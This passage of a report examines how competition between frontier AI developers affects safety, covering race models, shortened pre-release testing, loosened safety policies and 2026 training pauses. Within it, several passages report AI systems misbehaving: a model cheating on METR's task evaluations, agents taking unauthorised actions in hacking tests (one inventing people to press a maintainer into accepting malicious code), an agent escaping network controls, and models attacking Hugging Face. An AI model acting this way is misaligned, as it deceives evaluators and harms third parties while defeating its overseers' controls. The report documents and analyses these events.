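5. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number e measures hostility. When e is 1, teams think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If μ is small, teams differ little in skill, so a weak team can win by dropping its precautions. Skill matters more as μ grows.

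The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, so they all choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its s by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by d. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n), so more teams or more hostility mean less safety. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions.

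The table uses the model's formulas to show the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowing each other's capabilities raises the risk because teams can then see when cutting safety will help them win. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader takes so few precautions that it has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

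More teams usually make the race riskier, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

The model's main limitation is that each team chooses its safety level once and the first AI ends the race, whereas real companies release many systems and react to one another. The model also assumes that teams know how much danger each cut in safety adds, which nobody knows. It is therefore more useful for identifying which conditions make a race dangerous than for estimating the danger.

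### What the 2026 models add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies join, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they would expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*: a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

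According to the model, proposals to limit compute could also make a race between two or three companies more dangerous. More resources for each company always speed up AI, but when there are few companies they can lower the risk, because companies spend some of the extra resources on safety. The companies in the model make their choices only once, so the analysis leaves out how they would react to one another's progress.

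Fudenberg and Koh add those reactions in *Racing to Ruin*, where each of two companies develops AI until it decides to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster, because a company that stops first falls behind while its rival continues. The same happens if each thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic that will never stop.

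When trust is fairly low, learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can even do harm. A company that expects this news soon is tempted to keep going until it arrives, and if both companies do this, neither stops.

In their second paper, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let companies slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the danger begins when the leading company's AI gets ahead of it. Suppose that:

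- safety research advances half as fast as AI could at full speed
- a year of full-speed progress raises a company's own profits by 60% and lowers its rival's by 40%, as continuous rates
- the danger is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety.

The formulas give three outcomes. If the yearly rate of disaster is below 10%, the companies race. Between 10% and 30%, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 30%, racing is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

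This result gives little reason to hope that companies will slow down out of self-interest. In this example, they would race at a 9% yearly risk of disaster, far more than most people would accept. Faster safety research helps, because companies then give up less progress by slowing AI development to match it. If safety advances nine-tenths as fast as AI could, the two thresholds fall to 2% and 6%.

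Secrecy makes restraint harder, since developers often use new models internally before the public sees them. In the first example, a company that secretly works at full speed for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. If the yearly rate of disaster is 11% and companies discount future profits at 25% a year, keeping pace with safety works only if each discovers the other's cheating within about four months. At 15%, they have about 20 months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to detect cheating sooner.

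This need not contradict the older finding that knowledge about rivals is dangerous. Teams in the 2013 model use that knowledge to decide how much safety to cut, while companies here use it to punish a rival that breaks a truce. Evaluators could therefore confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing its models' capabilities to rivals.

The second paper also models only two companies, and both know exactly how far safety research has progressed. They can't speed up that research by spending more on it, and they care about a disaster only because it would end their profits.

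Greater danger restrains companies in some models, but not in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. If a rival will cause the catastrophe anyway, a company can't avoid it by waiting, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice. Greater danger encourages a company to wait only if it believes that waiting would make a disaster less likely.

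### How ChatGPT changed its rivals' plans

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, partly because some executives feared that another company would release a chatbot first. The New York Times reported two months later that OpenAI had been preparing to launch its stronger model, GPT-4, but staff quickly prepared a chatbot based on an older model.

Google already had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, which it had announced in 2021 but not released to the general public. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Google's leaders had told staff the company was moving more cautiously than a start-up because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation. Within days, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023, the Times reported that Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year and demonstrate a search engine with a chatbot.

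Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was also in a hurry. In early January 2023, The Information reported that Microsoft hoped to add OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, by the end of March. Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February, the day after Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google.

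Both companies soon had problems with their chatbots. Alphabet's share price fell after Bard made a mistake in an advertisement. Bing's chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and Microsoft then limited the length of conversations.

Google gave a clear reason for waiting in December and announced a product in February, which is good evidence that a rival's release can quickly end a company's caution. But rivalry wasn't the only cause, because ChatGPT also showed how much people wanted a chatbot. By one estimate, it had 100 million monthly users by January. Even a company with no competitors might have changed its plans after seeing that demand.

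### What AI workers asked for in July 2026

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day, which has 1,134 signatures, about a quarter of them anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Willison.

The signatories included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn employee counts, that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He noticed that SpaceX's AI division was conspicuously missing.

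The letter warned that AI could soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people can understand or control it. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories admitted that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

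OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said OpenAI helped shape its wording, according to Axios. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that applies the same rules to everyone at the same time and includes a way to verify a slowdown.

Signing required little of the companies, because the letter did not commit any of them to wait. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that it was still "softpedaling" the danger. But the letter is strong evidence that people inside the industry see the same problem as the economists. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies can have a selfish reason to support common rules, since the rules ease the pressure to give up safety to keep up with rivals.

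### Competition law

The companies could solve the two-company problem by agreeing to wait, but that may be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they sell. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned that competition law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested.

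Good intentions may not protect developers from antitrust law if they agree to delay together. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court ruled that competitors can't defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that defended a joint delay by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

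A company may legally wait on its own, and companies may jointly ask the government for a rule that binds them all. They can also work together on some things. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information about attempts to copy their models.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety, but only models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that fear of competition law may keep companies from sharing unreleased models. That would be a serious loss, since testing is most useful before release.

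The government could reduce this fear by explaining what it allows. In February 2026, its competition agencies asked for comments on new guidance about collaboration between competitors, according to the Mercatus Center. Two months later, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" without unlawful collaboration (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, Semafor). Clearer guidance would help with shared testing, but companies that want to agree on release dates would probably still need a law or a government order.

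### The American lead over China

A US law could make every American company wait, but it couldn't bind Chinese ones. No higher authority can penalize either government for breaking an agreement, so any agreement between them has to rely on repeated dealings and proof that each side is complying. Without an agreement, the United States can wait only as long as its lead allows.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and Gan uses this estimate in his analysis of how long a delay can last. The research group Epoch AI earlier estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average after 2023. Comparisons of public models may understate the lead, since American companies have stronger models they haven't released.

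The AI Futures Project thinks that if the leading country stopped improving its models, its rival would need about a year to catch up. This is longer than the lead itself, probably because followers learn from the leader's new models and would have fewer to learn from. If the rival closed the gap steadily, a three-month halt would use up about a quarter of the lead, and a one-year halt all of it. The extra two years at the upper end of Amodei's proposal would put the rival well ahead, unless the United States slowed down instead of stopping or China slowed down too.

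American companies are far enough ahead of Chinese ones to test for longer, which weakens the claim that competition with China rules out even a short delay. Over a few months, each company has more to fear from its American competitors, and a US rule could make them all wait together.

### Whether a careful leader pulls others upward

Anthropic responds to the rivalry problem with what Amodei calls a "race to the top". A company that builds leading models and is visibly careful pressures others to be careful too, because customers, staff and governments start to expect it. On this view, a careful company that stayed out of the race would leave less careful ones to set the standards.

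Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic's example was probably not the only reason the others followed. Bengio and colleagues say that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence on how well these work over the long term.

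A model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues supports a more demanding version. In it, if one company convincingly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Anthropic, by contrast, has mostly tried to be careful while keeping up with the fastest developers.

Critics object that a leading developer also speeds up its rivals. Each strong model it releases shows competitors what is possible, takes some of their customers and gives them a reason to hurry. ChatGPT pushed Google to move faster even though Google already had a chatbot. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers from a leader's model, a form of copying that the American companies are trying to stop.

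Both effects can happen at once, and nobody has measured which is larger. Rivals can easily copy a safety document and still release their next model on schedule. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to postpone pretraining by at least six weeks is a better test of the idea, because a rival that copied it would have to slow down somewhat.

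## How the pressure shortens testing and loosens safety policies

Since 2023, developers have tested models for fewer days and relaxed their own rules on what counts as safe enough. Competition to release quickly explains much of this, but so do better testing tools and changed opinions about the risks.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. It cited eight people who worked for OpenAI or for outside testing groups, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with later models, which one called "reckless" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

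OpenAI told the newspaper that testing took less time because the company had made it more efficient, partly through automation. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Published testing times allow a rough check. Most of the times in the table come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who had an AI model search developers' and testers' reports and then spot-checked the results. The GPT-4 figure comes from the Financial Times, and the last row comes from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body.

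| Model | Release | Testers | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | 6 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside experts | about 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
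| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 19 days |

OpenAI began recruiting GPT-4's testers in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT set off the rush to release chatbots. Testing time dropped sharply in 2024 and has since varied between a few days and three weeks, with no steady trend.

Six months of testing would now be hard to fit between releases. If OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 for six months from April 2026, it would have finished in October. By then it had released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

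A European Union code of practice from July 2025 recommends a much more modest 20 working days for most tests of serious risks. No test in the table since GPT-4o lasted that long. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 16 working days before its release, so four more would have moved the release from 17 to 23 November. That six-day delay would cost about $1.2 billion at the $200 million a day estimated earlier for a company with Anthropic's revenue. Even a short extension is expensive if the developer expects the tests to find nothing new.

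### What testers miss

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that with more time, testers can design tests for a particular model, fix mistakes in them and run them again. Testers with only a few days mostly have to use their existing tests, and are more likely to miss or overestimate a dangerous ability.

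Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows what a second week of testing can add. One of its tests asks a model for help evading the checks that suppliers run on synthetic DNA orders. OpenAI normally blocks such requests with separate filters. SecureBio also received a version with these filters turned off, so it could see whether the model itself would refuse.

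1. SecureBio got access on 26 October and sent its first findings on 30 October. The model had refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them.
2. OpenAI supplied an updated version on 6 November.
3. SecureBio repeated the test, and the new version refused every request.
4. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

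With only eight days, as it had for GPT-5.5, SecureBio could have found the fault but not checked the repair. The filters blocked every request throughout, so the fault mattered mainly for people who got past the filters or were allowed to use the model without them.

Some tests cannot be finished even in a window of several weeks. Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory trial to measure how much its models help people with biology. It complained that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

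Other tests fail for reasons that more time would not fix. METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a person would need. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length |
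|---|---:|
| Count it as failure | about 11 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these numbers reliable. Another month of testing with the same tasks would have produced more cheating without giving METR a better way to count it. METR needed harder tasks with fewer loopholes, which it could have built before the model arrived. In November, METR staff warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

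Automation can make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, and it set a goal of building an automated method that would do at least as well as all of them combined. In October 2026, it announced that it had met the goal nearly three months early, based on a comparison of the two on its filters for biological weapons (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). Software can repeat a known kind of attack far more often than people can.

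Automation is less useful when testers don't yet know what to look for, or have to judge what a strange result means. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, described the AI tools that investigators used on the records of the Hugging Face attack as "super, super unreliable" (Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI's explanation for its shorter tests is therefore convincing for standard checks, but not for dangers like the ones GPT-4's testers needed two months to find.

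### Testers depend on the companies they test

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to test models than before, in a few cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share one connection to the model, with capped usage. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said the windows were short because companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side" (Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

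Deeper access can come with restrictions. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and let it read the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and let OpenAI review its report. OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

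A company can also refuse access altogether. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. Weeks earlier, AISI had published a finding that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions that agents took in its hacking tests. One agent invented people to urge the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code.

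The timing looks bad, but Anthropic's reason is not public. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so government restrictions may be part of the reason. However, AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 under similar restrictions.

### Checks that come after the event

Outside testing usually happens shortly before a public release, when staff may already have used the model for weeks. If a company never plans to release a model, outsiders may not test it at all. For example, outsiders studied the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack only after the attack. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a dangerous model can do harm long before its release.

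In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published shortly before the attack, reviewers advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff used a model widely. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. This check is internal, so it doesn't give outsiders earlier access.

Testers may also receive a different version of the model from the one the public gets. METR, for example, spent its seven days testing an earlier version of GPT-4.5. A former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to release a different model from the one tested, and OpenAI replied that the versions were basically identical. That may often be true, but GPT-6.2 Astra went from refusing 2.1% of dangerous requests to refusing all of them in less than two weeks. A late change could also make a model less safe,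 and testers who had already finished would not notice.

Companies sometimes publish safety reports only after releasing a model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published its sabotage risk report five days later, according to the change log in the model's system card. Anthropic had promised such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. Customers were therefore using the model before outsiders could examine this part of the safety case.

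A company may have the evidence when it decides to release a model, even if the report is published later. OpenAI had SecureBio's full findings before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, though SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, 15 days after the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on the day of the release. Late publication mainly harms outsiders, who lose the chance to object while the developer can still easily change its decision.

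### What the policies allow if a rival is less careful

OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, within a week of the Financial Times report. OpenAI added a clause about what it may do if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It may then change its own requirements, but promises that it would first:

- confirm that the risks have really changed
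- admit publicly that it is making the change
- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

This version was still in force in June 2026, when METR used its thresholds to judge GPT-5.6 Sol.

The clause makes some sense, because strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But it could let standards fall step by step. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could argue that lowering its figure to 70% adds little risk, since anyone it fails to stop could have used the rival's model. A third company could then cite both competitors to justify weakening its own safeguards. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has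 met the clause's conditions.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision went further. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that since 2023 the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. From October 2024, however, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

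The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company gave several reasons for the change in its announcement:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they did not persuade other companies or governments to act.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
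- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. A RAND report found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, puts more weight on competition. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this "has not yet arisen". The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost, and an executive told Time that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor).

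Anthropic's promises to delay now depend on what its rivals do. The main promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
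| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it does |
| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A rival with such a model has weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last situation is the most likely one in a close race, and the one where a firm promise would cost the most.

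Anthropic did add some protections. It must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by the risks that rivals already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. It must also describe how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation. Outsiders can therefore criticise a risky decision more easily, but the policy no longer forbids it. It is unclear whether Anthropic has yet released a model that the old policy would have held back.

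### The July 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, grades leading developers' safety practices twice a year. In July 2026 it found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger levels.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety policy | Existential safety |
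|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts used public documents and a survey, and considered evidence only up to 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face attack. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping very powerful AI under control.

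These grades are expert opinions about published practices and don't measure how likely each company is to cause harm. Several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, and four of the nine companies did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral, one of the four, objected that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safeguards. An overall grade also hides individual changes. Anthropic kept its C+ after dropping its promise to pause, although the reviewers urged it to reverse that decision.

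### Staff who disagreed

Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, who were among the people closest to these decisions, both resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Their accounts are first-hand, but people who leave in protest are not a representative sample of the staff.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own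 interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a real rule about confidential information and enforce it more strictly against critics. Public information doesn't settle the matter, and the dismissals are weak evidence of commercial pressure.

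The dismissals could still affect testing. In June, METR had seen OpenAI's willingness to tell it about internal incidents as a good sign for safety. It also thought that testing before release could not show whether models were learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring, because finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems. Outside testers therefore rely on employees to tell them what has gone wrong. The three researchers fear that the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement. If so, METR and others may hear about fewer problems, no matter how long they have to test a model.

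### How much of this competition explains

The case that competition has weakened safety practices is strongest for safety policies, because the companies themselves cite competition as a reason for loosening them. In his November essay, Amodei calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real". But competition is also a convenient explanation, since it puts part of the blame on other companies.

Other changes reflect new opinions about testing or risk. In October 2024 Anthropic moved its full assessments from every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. The change looks like a looser rule but may have produced better tests. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI may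 have made that change for reasons unrelated to competition.

Companies sometimes loosen a safety policy for a plausible reason but at a suspiciously convenient time. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its next level of security did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. It argued that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get past a model's safeguards than to steal the model. But Anthropic first applied that security level to its models that same month, so the change made the standard easier to meet just when the company needed to meet it.

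The evidence that commercial pressure has shortened testing is mostly circumstantial. Testing times fell sharply after the chatbot race began, and testers say they need longer, but automation has also made some tests faster. A developer could measure what testers miss when they have less time by giving one team a week with a model and another two months, then comparing what they find. No developer seems to have published such a comparison.

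Companies have also tightened their standards while competing. SecureBio had more than twice as long to test GPT-6.2 Astra as GPT-5.5, and OpenAI tightened its rules for internal use after the Hugging Face attack. By 30 November Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The race was at least as intense in the autumn of 2026 as it had been in the spring, so competition alone cannot have determined how careful these companies were. By autumn, however, their models had attacked other organisations, and the attacks were widely known.

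## Delays taken and proposed, and how much time they gain

Developers have delayed their own models several times, usually for weeks or months and on terms they set themselves. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but at first published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It published the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Starting in 2022, Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for about a year.

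Both delays kept a finished model from the public. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed training, which can slow the development of stronger models as well as the sale of current ones.

### The halt OpenAI announced in August 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused any part of AI development over a safety concern.

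OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement from 18 August, shows that the company stopped different work for different lengths of time:

- Immediately after the attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then decided case by case what else could resume.
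- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy.
- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. That run had still not started on 18 August.

Smaller training runs and tests continued, along with other research and product work. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems, attack them to look for weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. Before the attack, OpenAI had concentrated its monitors on the work it considered riskiest. The monitors now cover all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

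OpenAI allowed each kind of work to resume once it met the new security rules, and safety research moved to the new systems first. For the largest run, the company also wanted more evidence of alignment. It did not publish a threshold for ending the halt.

The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the halt did. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it covers, though the figure varies widely. A team with a fixed supply of compute would then need 120 units for every 100 units of research, so it would do about 17% less research. Over a year, it would lose about two months of work, roughly four times as much as in a two-week halt.

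On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might be skilled enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety policy, which committed it to pausing development while it worked out further safeguards. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had not announced a release date, so the length of the delay is unclear, but GPT-6 Astra was on sale by October.

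Four days before OpenAI's announcement that summer, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thought OpenAI's halt could be a guide for others. In her view, pacing means that developers give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety, rather than waiting for a fixed period.

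Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left OpenAI if the company had not paused. Several senior safety staff had recently left. A developer that depends on a few specialists may therefore have a commercial reason to delay, although Freedman also expected market pressure to influence how long such efforts last.

### The 11-day halt in September

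OpenAI paused training again in September, for 11 days, after an agent under test got past the new controls. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the pause applied to the company's most advanced models. OpenAI also stopped running its most capable models, so researchers could not use them for other work, but it could still run weaker ones.

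This time OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap in its network controls and carrying out more simulated attacks on the system. These conditions were clearer than those in August, but the company still judged for itself whether it had met them.

The controls had failed about a month after OpenAI announced them. OpenAI had attacked its own systems during the first halt too, but had missed this gap. A longer halt in the summer might have exposed the gap, but only if the testers had thought of the route the agent later found. The second halt is therefore weak evidence that the first was too short, and stronger evidence that a developer should be ready to stop more than once.

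### Anthropic's postponement

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei explained the decision in his second essay on pacing, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had decided the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time, and that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay.

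Research and development continued, as did sales of existing models. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and worked mainly on alignment and protecting its model weights from theft. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is hard to interpret that number without knowing how serious the issues were. Anthropic also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model, delaying both its own and its customers' use of the model.

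The postponement will end in January if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress, and later if it isn't. The company alone makes that judgement.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety, so it was giving something up whatever its original schedule was. An outsider who could see the training plans from before and after the decision could settle the question by comparing them.

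Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the finished model also comes out six weeks late, the lost revenue would be about $8 billion, based on the earlier estimate of $200 million a day. Investors did not visibly object. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published the essay, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. Many things move a share price in one morning, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer delay.

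### Evaluators inside the companies

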